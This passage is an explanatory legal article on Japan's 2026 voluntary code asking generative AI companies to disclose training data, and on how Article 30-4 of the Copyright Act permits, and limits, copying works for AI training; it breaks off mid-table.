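# Japan's 2026 AI training-data disclosure code and Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act

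## What are the code and Article 30-4, and why does Japan have both?

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets anyone, within limits, use copyrighted works without the owner's permission, including to train an AI system, when the purpose is not to enjoy what the works express. The Principles Code ("the code") is a non-binding document that the Japanese government adopted on 25 August 2026. It asks companies that offer generative AI to the public to publish an outline of their training data and to answer certain questions about whether a given web address is among their sources.

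### Training, exceptions and voluntary codes

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music or program code on request. Each relies on a model, which a developer trains by running a huge collection of existing works through it. Software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output follows the patterns in the collection. The developer copies the works when downloading them, storing them and loading them into a computer. Ueno (2024), in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, explains that Japanese law treats such input as reproduction, an act reserved to the copyright owner, and that a company can infringe even if the copies never leave its premises. The Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第８回）* (2025), the minutes of an expert panel's meeting in October 2025, record an estimate by Okazaki, a language-model researcher at the Institute of Science Tokyo, that training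 one large language model takes about 30 trillion words.

A copyright exception is a rule in the statute that allows a defined kind of use without the owner's permission. According to the same Cabinet Office minutes, Ueno reminded the panel that Japan's Act also gives owners no claim to compensation for AI training. For uses outside the exception, the developer needs a licence or risks a lawsuit. An exception for training covers only training, and Ueno stresses that it does not excuse output that copies a protected work.

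The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* (the provisional English title) is a non-binding code. It sets out conduct the government hopes for, but a company that ignores it breaks no law, and any force it has comes mostly from publicity. It takes its "comply or explain" method from stewardship codes, a tool of corporate governance. A company either follows a principle or publishes its reasons for not following it, and customers, creators and the press can then judge those reasons.

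### An exception older than generative AI

Japan introduced its first exception for computer analysis of works in 2009, as Article 47-7 of the Copyright Act. Ueno describes it as the world's first exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. The United Kingdom followed in 2014, Germany in 2017 and the European Union in 2019. In 2018 Japan's parliament amended the Act and moved data analysis into a new provision, Article 30-4. The revised Act took effect on 1 January 2019, according to the National Law Review's *Japan's New Draft Guidelines on AI and Copyright* (2024).

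The new article covers uses with no enjoyment purpose, meaning the user does not aim to experience the thoughts or feelings expressed in a work or let others experience them. Data analysis is one of the examples it lists. Under a closing clause, the proviso, the exception does not apply where a use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

Even with those limits, the exception is broad. Anyone may use it for any analytical purpose, copyright owners cannot opt out, and developers do not need to have had lawful access to the material. Ueno acknowledges that strict comparison between countries is difficult, but considers the Japanese exception more robust than foreign ones for these reasons, and has long promoted Japan as a "paradise" for machine learning. Parliament passed the amendment before the chatbots and image generators that later caused the argument had reached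 the public.

### Complaints, and two groups of experts

By 2023, publishers and artists were objecting that AI developers had taken their work without asking. In an opinion dated 2 November 2023, *ＡＩ時代における知的財産権に関する意見*, the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association called for an urgent amendment of Article 30-4. It wanted copyright owners at least to be able to refuse to have their work used for training, or else a system that required developers to get permission. It argued that lawmakers had not foreseen the harm that such capable AI systems could do.

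The association's second argument was about the wording. It argued that because people use generative AI to satisfy intellectual and emotional wants, it is a stretch to say that training such a system has no enjoyment purpose. But the statutory test concerns enjoyment of what the copied work itself expresses, and someone who enjoys a chatbot's answer is not necessarily enjoying any particular newspaper article.

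Creators were also divided. At a government hearing in October 2023, the newspaper association pressed for a revision of Article 30-4, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese foundation concerned with software and law. The manga artist Takahiro Ozawa said at the same hearing that generative AI brings manga production more benefit than harm.

A subcommittee of the Cultural Council, an advisory body under the Agency for Cultural Affairs, held the hearing. The Agency administers the Copyright Act (Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya, *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, 2025). The subcommittee's members were "law scholars, lawyers, judges and other experts", as quoted in Copyright Agency's *Japan Copyright Office on AI and Copyright* (2024). According to Ueno, who was a member, it met seven times between 26 July 2023 and 29 February 2024 and received 24,938 public comments, 73 of them from organisations. On 15 March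 2024 the subcommittee published the General Understanding, which sets out how existing copyright law applies to AI training, to AI output that resembles earlier works, and to whether AI output can itself have copyright. The document interprets Article 30-4 without amending it, and it does not bind courts.

Meanwhile, the Cabinet Office had convened an expert panel on intellectual property rights in the AI era, which first met on 4 October 2023. In the Cabinet Office's minutes of that meeting, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第１回）* (2023), Nasuno, then head of its intellectual property secretariat, noted that the Agency's council was already examining copyright. The panel would instead look at how AI affects other intellectual property rights, at technical safeguards, and at ways of returning revenue to creators.

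Okada, a lawyer on the panel, argued that the two groups needed to work closely together despite the split, because even a careful interpretation of the Copyright Act by the Agency might have no practical effect unless AI companies became reasonably transparent and accountable. Tamura, another member, called Article 30-4 a splendid provision and wanted to keep its basic design, describing the creators' alarm as the friction of a transitional period. The 2026 disclosure code grew out of Okada's argument more than the newspapers' requests.

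### The AI Promotion Act of 2025

The panel discussed a draft interim report on 22 April 2024 and then did not meet for eighteen months. During that time, Japan adopted the AI Promotion Act, a general law to promote AI research and the use of AI. According to One Asia Lawyers' guide *日本の AI 法制* (2026), parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025, most of it took effect on 4 June, and the rest took effect on 1 September.

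The Act is a framework law of 28 articles with no penalties. Most of its provisions address the state and local governments. Only Article 7 really concerns companies, which must try to make active use of AI and must cooperate with national and local government measures. Article 3 connects the Act to copyright. It makes transparency a basic principle because improper development or use of AI may encourage copyright infringement, among other harms. Article 13 directs the state to prepare guidelines, and Article 16 directs it to study cases in which AI has led to violations of people's rights and to give guidance or advice based on its findings.

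The code draws on the "spirit" of this Act, which leaves the code's legal basis vague. The Japan Association of New Economy's *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）に対する提出意見案* (2026), a business federation's comments on the draft, asked the government to specify which article the code was based on. The final text names none. The Act therefore gives the code a rationale, mainly the link in Article 3 between infringement and transparency, but no power to compel anyone.

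### From the panel's return to adoption

The panel met again on 24 October 2025. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, Nakahara, by then head of the secretariat, explained the reasons. Japanese companies were using generative AI at work less than companies abroad, and creators lacked opportunities to earn money from the use of their works. Because AI companies disclosed so little, businesses risked litigation by using their systems and hesitated to do so. The secretariat was considering something like a guideline to accompany the new Act. The official case for disclosure therefore rested at least as much on the concerns of businesses using AI as on those of creators.

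Some members doubted that a voluntary guideline would be enough. The Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第９回）議事要旨* (2025), a summary of the meeting on 17 November, records the worry that domestic companies would comply while the global platforms ignored the guideline or gave explanations instead of complying. It records a proposal to amend the Copyright Act as well, so that generative AI companies would have to respect paywalls and robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) should not collect.

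The government kept the code voluntary. It sought public comments on a draft from 26 December 2025 to 26 January 2026 and received 2,161 submissions, 99 of them from companies and other organisations, according to the Cabinet Office's *パブリックコメントで寄せられた主な意見* (2026). Some respondents welcomed the draft as a breakthrough. Others wanted binding rules, or legislation if a certain number of companies failed to follow the code.

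On 18 August 2026 the panel approved a revised text. Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* correctly describes it as a non-binding code from which companies may depart if they explain why, although the headline wrongly implies that disclosure is mandatory. According to the minutes of the meeting, the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026), the secretariat called the code soft law, promised continual review and accepted that legislation might have to follow if experience showed a need for it.

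The code was adopted a week later, on 25 August. Akinai (2026), in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*, reports that Onoda, the minister for intellectual property strategy, hoped for a virtuous circle in which people who felt safe using generative AI would use it more and so encourage its development. The secretariat began accepting companies' notifications on 26 October 2026.

### Who is responsible for what

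The division of labour from 2023 has lasted. The Agency for Cultural Affairs administers the Copyright Act, including Article 30-4, and the council that advises it produced the General Understanding. The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, published the code (National Diet Library, *知的財産戦略本部、生成AIの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コードを公表*, 2026). The Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat runs the code day to day.

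Under the Cabinet Office's published terms, the secretariat only supplies reference forms, encourages companies to join, and keeps a public list of those that have notified it, with links to their disclosures. It does not review what companies submit or answer inquiries from third parties, so a creator who thinks a disclosure is false cannot expect it to investigate. A creator who believes a developer has gone beyond Article 30-4 has to go to court.

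### How the two might work together

Japan thus kept a wide exception and added a request for openness about how companies use it. Okada gave the panel a reason for this combination in October 2025, according to Cabinet Office minutes. In Japan, training on pirated copies or disregarding robots.txt does not by itself make the copying unlawful. Okada argued that companies should therefore have to disclose whether they do these things, and that a false disclosure should count against them. The argument makes sense as policy, but it leaves open the legal question of whether anything a company publishes or omits under the code can affect Article 30-4's protection of its copying.

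The other question is whether disclosure under the code is meant to help creators bring claims where the exception does not apply, and whether it can. Okada told the same meeting that as long as training remains a black box, copyright owners will find it hard to enforce the claims they have. Koji Okumura of Keio University said disclosure should serve first to let users know what they are using, although owners might eventually rely on it in court too. If it looks like a way of collecting material for lawsuits, Okumura said, companies will naturally disclose as little as they can. Both were speaking ten months before the government settled the code's text.

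## What does Article 30-4 allow?

In Japan, a creator can bring a copyright claim over training itself only if Article 30-4 does not protect the copying. The more copying the article protects, the less a training-data disclosure can help such a claim. Only the Japanese text has legal force, and the government's English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Copyright Act* (1970), differs from the current Japanese wording of the article at one point that matters for AI. The fullest official explanation is the Agency for Cultural Affairs' (2019) commentary, *デジタル化・ネットワーク化の進展に対応した柔軟な権利制限規定に関する基本的な考え方*, which does not bind courts.

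### The general rule

The article consists of a general rule, three examples and the proviso. The general rule permits use without an enjoyment purpose "in any way and to the extent considered necessary".

"In any way" covers every use that the Act reserves to copyright owners, including copying, sending over a network, transferring copies, translating and adapting. The Agency concludes that a company may collect works to train its own AI system and may also pass the collection to another developer, as long as the recipient uses it only to develop AI. The rule also covers unpublished works. The Agency's reason is that someone who gathers huge amounts of material from the internet cannot realistically check whether the person who posted each item had the right to do so.

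Article 30-4 allows use "to the extent considered necessary" but sets no numerical limit. The Agency's example is a maker of washi, traditional Japanese paper, who prints artworks on a new sheet to see how ink and gold leaf look. If the maker prints far more than the test needs, a court may infer that the pictures themselves were part of the purpose. This limit seems unlikely to restrain an AI developer who can show that the model improves with more data.

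The most important condition is that the use has no enjoyment purpose. AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection*, from an international association of intellectual property specialists, words the test in English as whether an act aims at "satisfying the intellectual and mental desire" of a viewer through viewing the work. Only people can enjoy a work in this sense. On the Agency's reading, an AI system that processes a novel during training does not enjoy it, and neither does the developer who stores the novel for that purpose.

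Courts look at the circumstances of a use as well as its stated purpose. A company that invites the public to a "test screening", supposedly to develop more moving film techniques, is still showing a film for people to enjoy. The exception does not apply even if enjoyment is only a secondary aim. The Agency gives the example of an electronics shop that plays a commercial Blu-ray disc so that customers can compare televisions, but knows that some of them will simply watch the film.

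For computer programs, which people rarely read for pleasure, the Agency treats the program's function as the thing a user enjoys. Running a program to get its benefits therefore involves an enjoyment purpose, but taking it apart to study how it works does not.

### The three examples and the proviso

Item (i) covers tests to develop technology that records or otherwise uses works, such as playing music to check the sound of a new loudspeaker.

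Item (ii) covers data analysis, which means extracting elements such as language, sounds or images from a large amount of information and comparing, classifying or otherwise analysing them. The Agency places AI training under this item. The definition does not require a large number of works. A single piece of music can be enough, because its sound contains a large amount of information.

Item (iii) covers processing in which no human perceives what the work expresses, such as when a computer makes copies in the background. It does not cover running a computer program.

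These are illustrations, so a use that fits none of them still qualifies if it has no enjoyment purpose. Lawyers disagree about whether a use that fits one of them always qualifies. Ueno reports that Yasuyuki Echi and Makiko Takabe consider data analysis always free of an enjoyment purpose, because the statute lists it as an example of such use. The General Understanding rejects that view where the person doing the analysis also has an enjoyment purpose. Ueno finds the General Understanding's position understandable because a separate provision, Article 47-5, deals with analysis services that show users small parts of works. If Article 30-4 covered all analysis regardless of any other purpose, the limits in Article 47-5 would lose much of their point.

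Whether the proviso applies depends on the kind of work, its purpose and how someone uses it. According to the Agency, lawmakers added the proviso because such an open rule might cover uses nobody could yet foresee, and because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires such a safeguard.

### The theory: no audience, no loss

The Agency reasons that people pay to read a novel or watch a film because they expect it to satisfy an intellectual or emotional want. Copyright gives the owner control over earlier steps, such as copying and transmission, rather than over the reading or watching itself, so that the owner can collect payment before the work reaches its audience. On this reasoning, if a copy will never reach an audience, the owner loses no paying reader or viewer, and there is no reason to control that copy.

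In the lecture slides *柔軟な権利制限規定について*, Maeda (2019) of Kobe University presents the question of which interest copyright protects as the background to the whole 2018 reform. A 2017 official report had sorted uses into three layers by how much they were likely to harm copyright owners. Uses that ordinarily cause no harm, including those now under Article 30-4, received the most flexible rule. Uses that cause slight harm, such as displaying a short extract beside a search result, received a tighter one. The report left parliament to decide specifically on uses that serve a public policy, where the harm may be greater.

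The main objection to this theory is that although nobody reads the copies inside a training collection, the resulting model may produce works that compete with the originals. Ueno reports on commentators who argue that training a system specifically on one creator's works could damage that creator's future sales. Their argument is about the proviso, but it also counts against the theory, since the copyright owner would lose sales because of a copy nobody perceived.

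Matsushita (2025), a practising lawyer, gives the fullest reply in *機械学習への著作権法30条の4の適用について*, arguing that machine learning involves no human perception, so there is no enjoyment purpose to look for. In Matsushita's view, the difficulty arises when an AI system produces something similar to an existing work. The copyright owner can then pursue whoever is responsible for that output, so reading the exception broadly at the training stage does not harm copyright owners.

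That reply is convincing for output that copies protected expression. It does not help an illustrator who loses commissions because a model imitates their style, since copyright does not protect style and the illustrator has no claim over the output either. Matsushita answers that such practical disadvantages are not in themselves a reason to withdraw the exception. This is consistent with the rest of copyright law, which has never protected artists from competitors who work in a similar style. But the theory then shows only that training causes no loss of the kind copyright already recognised, and leaves open whether the law should recognise a new one.

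### How the exception grew between 2009 and 2018

Japan's 2009 exception for data analysis, the old Article 47-7, was one of several narrow provisions for particular technologies. Businesses complained that a harmless new use could still infringe if it fell slightly outside the wording. The government considered a general exception modeled on American fair use, under which courts weigh several factors to decide whether a use is fair. In 2012 parliament instead added further narrow provisions. One of them, for technical testing, was the first Article 30-4.

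The government returned to the question in July 2015, when it asked which uses needed better legal protection. It received 112 requests, according to Maeda, and prioritized a few, including information analysis, background copying and reverse engineering of programs. The 2017 report again rejected fair use. The Agency explains that most Japanese companies were careful to obey the law and reluctant to go to court, so they valued clear rules over flexible ones. The public did not understand copyright well, and a vague exception might have encouraged infringement. Japan also has no statutory damages (fixed sums that a court can award without proof of loss), so owners who sued often spent more than they recovered.

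The resulting compromise was an open-ended rule that covers only uses without an enjoyment purpose. Parliament passed it on 18 May 2018, merging the data-analysis and testing exceptions into the new Article 30-4. Ueno's 2021 article *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes* describes the 2018 provisions as very different from both American fair use and British fair dealing.

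| | Old Article 47-7 (2009) | Article 30-4 (in force since 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what does the analysis | A computer | A computer or a person |
| Kind of analysis | Statistical | Any |
| Permitted acts | Recording and adapting works | Any use, including supply to others |
| Protection for owners | Exclusion of databases made for data analysts | General proviso |

Parliament deleted the word "statistical" from the definition of data analysis. The Agency explains that this extends the definition to deep learning, the method behind today's generative AI. The official English version on Japanese Law Translation still has "other statistical analysis", so an English reader might think that a developer has to show that its training method is statistical, which Japanese law no longer requires.

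The testing exception grew as well. SOFTIC's comparison of the old and new texts shows that it formerly covered only published works.

The new article is less generous to users in one respect, because the old exceptions had no general clause about unreasonable prejudice. The Agency says that uses the old provisions were meant to allow remain lawful, since they are no more harmful than before. But lawmakers in 2009 were not thinking of systems that could write articles or draw manga, so this assurance may not cover training them.

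### What the article does not require

Article 30-4 is not limited to non-commercial use. The Agency for Cultural Affairs expressly includes use for profit, so a company may train a model and sell access to it.

Article 30-4 also does not require payment, unlike some other exceptions in the Act. Under Article 33, for instance, a publisher may print a work in a school textbook without permission but must inform the author and pay compensation.

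Article 30-4 also gives copyright owners no way to opt out. By contrast, Article 32 lets newspapers and magazines reprint government publicity material unless it carries an express prohibition, and EU law lets copyright owners reserve their works from most commercial data mining.

Article 30-4 does not require the source to be lawful, although the use of pirated material may still matter under the proviso. By contrast, the private-use exception in Article 30 does not cover a person who knowingly records music or video from an infringing transmission.

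### Can a contract forbid what the article allows?

A copyright owner who cannot opt out by notice may try to do so by contract. For example, a database company might sell subscriptions on terms that forbid customers from using the contents for AI training.

The Agency addresses the issue only for terms that forbid reverse engineering software. It considers that someone who ignores such terms does not infringe copyright, because Article 30-4 still applies, but warns that they need to pay attention to the terms. The same reasoning should apply to training, which relies on the same article. The customer would not be liable for copyright infringement but might be liable for breach of contract.

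The dispute is over whether the contractual ban is valid. The argument for validity is that people can generally promise not to do things the law permits, and Article 30-4 has no clause that cancels such promises. The argument against is that parliament chose not to give owners an opt-out, and they would effectively gain one if every website and dataset carried a standard ban on training. A court could apply Article 90 of the Civil Code to such a ban, which makes contracts void when they conflict with public policy.

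The argument that a restriction is valid is stronger when two companies negotiated it, perhaps in return for a lower price, than when a website imposes it on every visitor. Even a valid term binds only those who agreed to it. A company whose crawler collects openly available pages may never have accepted the site's terms, and a developer who receives the data from someone else has usually made no promise to the owner.

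### When a company trains its model abroad

Article 30-4 limits the rights that Japanese law grants, so it matters only where Japanese law governs the copying. Under the Berne Convention, the extent of protection depends on the law of the country where protection is claimed, which courts usually take to mean the country where the alleged infringement happened. If an American company copies Japanese novels onto servers in the United States and trains a model there, American law ordinarily decides whether that copying was lawful. The company cannot then use Article 30-4 as a defense, and the novelist gains nothing by showing that the company exceeded the article's limits. The novelist still has rights under American law, because members of the Convention protect each other's authors.

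The wording of Article 30-4 does not extend it to copying abroad. Where parliament wanted to apply Japanese standards to foreign conduct, it wrote that into the Act. For example, the private-copying rule in Article 30 covers transmissions from abroad that would infringe copyright if made in Japan. Even under that rule, the foreign transmission matters only for judging a person who makes a copy in Japan.

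Many projects span more than one country. If a company assembles a dataset in Japan and sends it to a developer overseas, Japanese law governs at least the copying in Japan. The Act does not state where copying takes place when engineers in Tokyo use rented servers in another country. The location of the servers is the natural starting point, but a court might give weight to where the people controlling them work.

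Output needs a separate analysis. If a model trained abroad reproduces a protected illustration for a user in Japan, the illustrator may have a claim under Japanese law over that reproduction. Information about the training data would then be useful in Japan mainly as evidence about the output, and Article 30-4 might never be at issue.

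## When does Article 30-4 not cover training?

Where Japanese law governs the copying, a developer loses the protection of Article 30-4 if it has an enjoyment purpose alongside the purpose of training, or if the proviso on unreasonable prejudice applies. The Act does not define either limit further. The most detailed official reading is the General Understanding of 15 March 2024, in which the subcommittee also recorded, mostly in footnotes, where opinions differed.

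On 31 July 2024 the Agency for Cultural Affairs followed the subcommittee's text with a *Checklist & Guidance* of practical advice for developers, users and copyright owners. The subcommittee had promised to revisit its text as court cases, technology and foreign law developed. In 2025 the Agency was still presenting the 2024 text abroad. Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, a set of slides for the World Intellectual Property Organization, describes the text as a way to address concerns without waiting for court precedents.

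As of early December 2026, no Japanese court appears to have published a judgment applying Article 30-4 to AI training. Recent cases concern related questions. TBS NEWS DIG's *【速報】声が「パブリシティ権」の保護対象と認める判決* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court held for the first time that the right of publicity, which protects the commercial value of a celebrity's identity, can cover a voice. The court dismissed the voice actor's claim because the videos that imitated his voice were no longer on TikTok. Kansai Television's *「人類皆殺しにしかねない」元開発者が警鐘のAI* (2026) reports that an Osaka company is suing a hair salon for copying images the company made with AI, and that the salon argues such images have no copyright. Until a court rules on training, the limits of Article 30-4 rest on official guidance and scholarly argument.

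### An enjoyment purpose alongside training

Article 30-4 does not cover copying if one of the developer's purposes, even a secondary one, is to enjoy the copied works. According to the General Understanding, a developer who wants to enjoy the pictures a model will generate does not, for that reason alone, have the purpose of enjoying the pictures in the training data. The developer does have that purpose if they want the model to reproduce what the training pictures express.

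The subcommittee's example involves fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller collection. Developers usually want a model to learn general patterns, but a model that adapts too closely to a few works starts to reproduce them, which is called overfitting. A developer who deliberately causes overfitting so that the model will output all or part of the works' creative expression has an enjoyment purpose.

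Fine-tuning on one creator's works is harder to classify. Some techniques need only a few pictures to make a model's output resemble a particular artist's work. Under the General Understanding, Article 30-4 does not apply if the developer's purpose is to produce output in which people can directly perceive the creative expression of the training works. Without that purpose, the exception still covers the training, even when the small collection strongly influences the output.

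This distinction depends on the basic rule that copyright protects expression but not ideas. The subcommittee reasoned that ownership of ideas could restrict free speech and scholarship, and that leaving ideas free leads to more works. It treated an artist's style as an idea. New scenes that a model draws with an illustrator's usual colours and mood therefore contain nothing the illustrator owns, and training a model to produce them has no enjoyment purpose.

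But the works in a small collection by one creator may share more than a style. If a manga artist draws the same character in every picture, for example, the pictures may share the character's face and costume, which can be protected expression. Fine-tuning a model to reproduce them falls outside the exception. AXIES, a Japanese association concerned with university information systems, likewise writes in its English summary of the Agency's guidance that the exception does not cover training on one creator's works to generate "the creative expressions of that creator".

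A developer is unlikely to announce an intention to reproduce other people's works, so a court would probably have to infer it. The General Understanding says that a few outputs resembling training works are not normally enough to infer this intention, but that such outputs can be one factor if they occur "remarkably" often. Ueno explains that the December 2023 draft lacked this word, and that the subcommittee added it after Ueno objected that developers might otherwise feel they had to prevent every frequent resemblance to keep the exception. Resemblances that users deliberately asked for do not count against the developer. One footnote also records the opinion that effective safeguards against infringing output can suggest that the developer had no enjoyment purpose.

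A list of training sources is therefore weak evidence of why a developer copied an artist's pictures. It can show that the developer copied them, but the artist is more likely to find evidence of the reason in the model's output.

### RAG and short extracts

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) raises the same issue outside training. The operator collects documents and converts their contents into a database of vectors, which are lists of numbers that let software compare passages by meaning. When a user asks a question, the software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer. Building the database involves copying the documents, so the operator needs permission or an exception for that step.

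Article 30-4 does not apply if an operator copies documents into a database so that its service's answers will reproduce all or part of the documents' creative expression. It can cover the copying if the operator does not intend this. For instance, a service that searches news reports and replies with the date of an election supplies a fact, which copyright does not protect.

When Article 30-4 does not apply, the operator may be able to use Article 47-5, an exception for search and analysis services that show small parts of works with their results. The use must be minor, judged by factors such as the proportion of the work used, the amount used and how precisely the service displays it. Article 47-5 also covers preparatory copying, including creating a vector database.

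Ueno gives two examples from earlier official and academic commentary. A plagiarism checker may display the passages that match a submitted article, and a medical service may show parts of the information it used to recommend a treatment. In both, the user mainly wants the result of the analysis, and the extract supports that result.

This may be harder to satisfy for an AI service that answers questions about the news. The use of the work must be incidental to the search or analysis, so Article 47-5 does not cover a service whose main purpose is to supply the creative expression of existing works. An answer that retells an article closely enough to replace it would probably fail for that reason, and perhaps also because the extract is no longer minor. The General Understanding applies the same reasoning to an image generator that builds part of an existing picture into a new one. The existing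 picture is then part of the result itself, so the operator generally needs permission.

### The proviso and databases sold for analysis

The proviso matters only when the use has no enjoyment purpose. Under the General Understanding, a court should ask whether the use competes with the copyright owner in the market for the work or obstructs a potential future market for it. The court would consider all the circumstances, including changes in technology and in how people use works.

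Lawyers agree on one example of copying that Article 30-4 does not cover. A company sells a database organised so that customers can easily analyse a large amount of information, and a developer copies it for analysis without paying. Customers pay for this use, so the developer's copy replaces a sale.

There is less agreement about how much further the proviso extends. Ueno argues that parliament wanted to widen the exception in 2018, so for the kinds of copying that the 2009 exception covered, the proviso should exclude only databases made for data analysts, as the old exception did. An upper house committee resolution from May 2018 supports this argument by stating that uses covered by the old exceptions should stay covered. The legal scholar Yasuyuki Echi disagrees. The subcommittee did not settle the question, and noted that its database example was not a complete list.

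The General Understanding considers how the example might apply to websites. Suppose a publisher lets people read articles on its website and also charges for an API, which lets a customer's software fetch data in a form ready for analysis. A developer avoids the fee by collecting the articles from the public pages. The General Understanding concludes that the proviso may apply if the developer's collection reproduces creative expression from the publisher's database.

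This condition is hard to meet. Japanese law treats a database as a copyright work only if its maker was creative in selecting the information or arranging it systematically. Ueno adds that the developer's collection must share that creative selection or arrangement, such as the editors' choice of which events to cover. In Ueno's view, an ordinary article archive that a publisher licenses for data mining is not the kind of database that triggers the proviso.

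### When a site blocks crawlers

A notice saying "no AI training" does not trigger the proviso, since Article 30-4 gives owners no opt-out. A technical block may matter more because it can be evidence that the owner sells or intends to sell a dataset.

According to the subcommittee, a court may infer that a website's owner plans to sell a dataset containing the site's contents if the site uses robots.txt or a password to block crawlers that collect training data, and the owner has previously made or licensed datasets for analysis. A developer who gets around the block and collects a large amount of that content may damage the future market for the dataset, and the proviso may then apply.

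The General Understanding mentions *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian* as publishers that block AI crawlers while offering licences and APIs for data mining. A site's block can count as evidence even if it covers only several of the main AI crawlers. If a site allows AI crawlers, that suggests no dataset of the relevant kind is on sale.

This part of the document was controversial from the start. One footnote records the opinion that getting around a block does not necessarily harm a future market, and that the proviso should not apply even when it does cause such harm. A comment on the draft, dated 12 February 2024 and available on a Meiji University website, objected that the subcommittee was going too far into hypothetical cases on which opinions differed widely. It argued that courts should decide these questions when real disputes arise.

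The argument for applying the proviso seems weakest when the dataset is only planned. In Ueno's view, the owner must show both similarity to the database and dependence on it. It is hard to see how a developer could have copied the selection or arrangement of a database that does not yet exist.

Even if the owner succeeds, the claim covers only the database, not the separate articles or pictures inside it. Ueno pressed for wording to make this clear, and the subcommittee added it at the final stage. A newspaper might therefore be able to ask a court to stop a crawler from reproducing its database, but a freelance photographer whose pictures are in that database would have no claim on this basis.

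Ueno criticises the Agency's *Checklist & Guidance* for obscuring this difference. The Agency advised copyright owners that they could legally prevent unauthorised training by arranging for someone to sell a collection containing their works as a training dataset. Ueno reads the General Understanding to mean that this would not let them prohibit training on the individual works. The proviso therefore offers more to publishers with carefully constructed datasets than to most individual creators.

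### Sales lost to competing AI output

Many creators worry more about losing work to AI than about losing dataset sales. JPAA (2025), an overview from the Japan Patent Attorneys Association, quotes a warning by newspaper publishers and other organisations about "the loss of creative opportunities for creators" who can no longer make a living.

The subcommittee accepted that large amounts of AI output in a creator's style could displace demand for that creator's work. But it concluded that this does not unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests if the output shares only ideas, such as style, with the training works. The proviso concerns only the owner's interests in the particular work the developer uses.

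Some members disagreed, arguing that "the interests of the copyright owner" can be broader than the losses caused by infringement, so the proviso could apply when AI output displaces demand for a particular creator or work. Ueno names Echi and Toshiya Kaneko among the commentators who take a similar view. According to Ueno, this was the only issue on which the subcommittee recorded such opposing opinions in the main text.

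Ueno sides with the majority and adds that the opposing view could discourage developers from making specialised models. Ueno also draws a comparison with software. A company that reverse-engineers a program under Article 30-4 may use its algorithms, which copyright does not protect, to write a competing program that reduces the original's sales, and Ueno doubts that the proviso would apply.

The software comparison is a good reason to favour the majority's reading, although the proviso does cover some losses that involve no infringing output. For example, a developer who copies an analysis database instead of buying it deprives the seller of a sale, even if the resulting model never reproduces anything. But that sale is of the same work the developer copied, whereas an illustrator who loses a commission to an AI imitator loses the sale of a work that does not yet exist.

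The person who generates such output may still be liable under other laws. The General Understanding mentions civil liability for intentional or negligent harm to someone's business interests, and claims based on personality rights. Parliament could also decide to protect creators' incomes more directly. Ryo Shimanami of Kobe University, who served on the subcommittee, told Kansai Television in September 2026 that something is wrong with a legal system if the people who sustain the creative industries cannot make a living under it. But Shimanami warned that overly strong rights could keep society from making good use of generative AI.

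### Collecting from pirate sites

Like the Agency in 2019, the subcommittee did not expect developers to check whether every item they collect is a lawful copy. Unauthorised copies range from whole manga volumes on a pirate site to social media posts that quote more of a work than the law allows.

The General Understanding says that developers who know a site carries pirated copies should strictly refrain from collecting training data there. However, it does not conclude that this knowledge alone removes the protection of Article 30-4.

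The main legal consequence is that a court becomes more likely to hold the developer responsible if the model later produces infringing output. The risk increases if the developer fine-tunes a model on a small collection so that the works strongly influence its output, realises that infringement is likely and fails to take available precautions.

One footnote gives a stricter opinion, that the proviso is more likely to apply if the developer knew, or should have known, that the copy was pirated. The market test gives this opinion some support, since a company that takes novels from a pirate site avoids buying them. But the subcommittee did not adopt the opinion, so it is uncertain whether a creator could challenge training on this ground. Evidence that a developer knowingly used a pirate site would be more useful in a dispute over the model's output.

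### Training and output are separate acts

Article 30-4 does not excuse infringing output, so courts have to judge output separately from training. If a lawfully trained model produces a close copy of an illustration, the illustrator can sue under the same rules that apply to a human copyist. The output must share the illustration's creative expression and depend on the illustration, and the training data may be evidence of that dependence.

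Unlawful training does not make every later output an infringement. If a model trained on unlawfully copied novels generates a weather report that resembles none of them, the novelists may have a claim over the training copies but not over the report.

The user who generates an infringing output is normally responsible for it. Under the General Understanding, the developer or service provider may also be responsible if the system often produces infringing output, or if the company knows that such output is likely and does nothing to prevent it. Effective safeguards make the company less likely to be liable, even if a user deliberately tries to obtain a copy.

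A user who uploads a picture as part of a request to an AI system also makes a copy of it. Article 30-4 may cover that copy because the system analyses it, but the exception does not apply if the user's purpose is to obtain something similar to the picture.

Copying that Article 30-4 does not cover can still be lawful under another exception. A person who trains a model at home for private use may rely on Article 30, but that article does not allow them to pass the training collection on to others. Similarly, a person may generate a picture for private use but may then need permission to post it online.

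If no exception applies and the copyright owner has not given permission, copying a work for training is infringement. The owner can ask a court to stop it, and can claim damages if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Intentional infringement can also be a crime. The court may order the developer to remove the work from a dataset if the developer is likely to infringe again by using it for future training. The subcommittee considered that an owner could not normally have the finished model destroyed, because a model is usually not a copy of the works it was trained on, but that this may be possible if the model is highly likely to generate output similar to those works.

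Under the General Understanding, seven common situations compare as follows.

| Situation | Does Article 30-4 cover the copying? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a general model on public web pages and does not aim to reproduce any work | Covered | Data analysis without an enjoyment purpose |
| A developer fine-tunes a model to reproduce the expression of particular works | Not covered | An enjoyment purpose exists alongside training |
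| A developer fine-tunes a model on one artist's works to imitate only the style | Disputed | The main view is that the exception applies; some members would consider the proviso if the output displaces demand |
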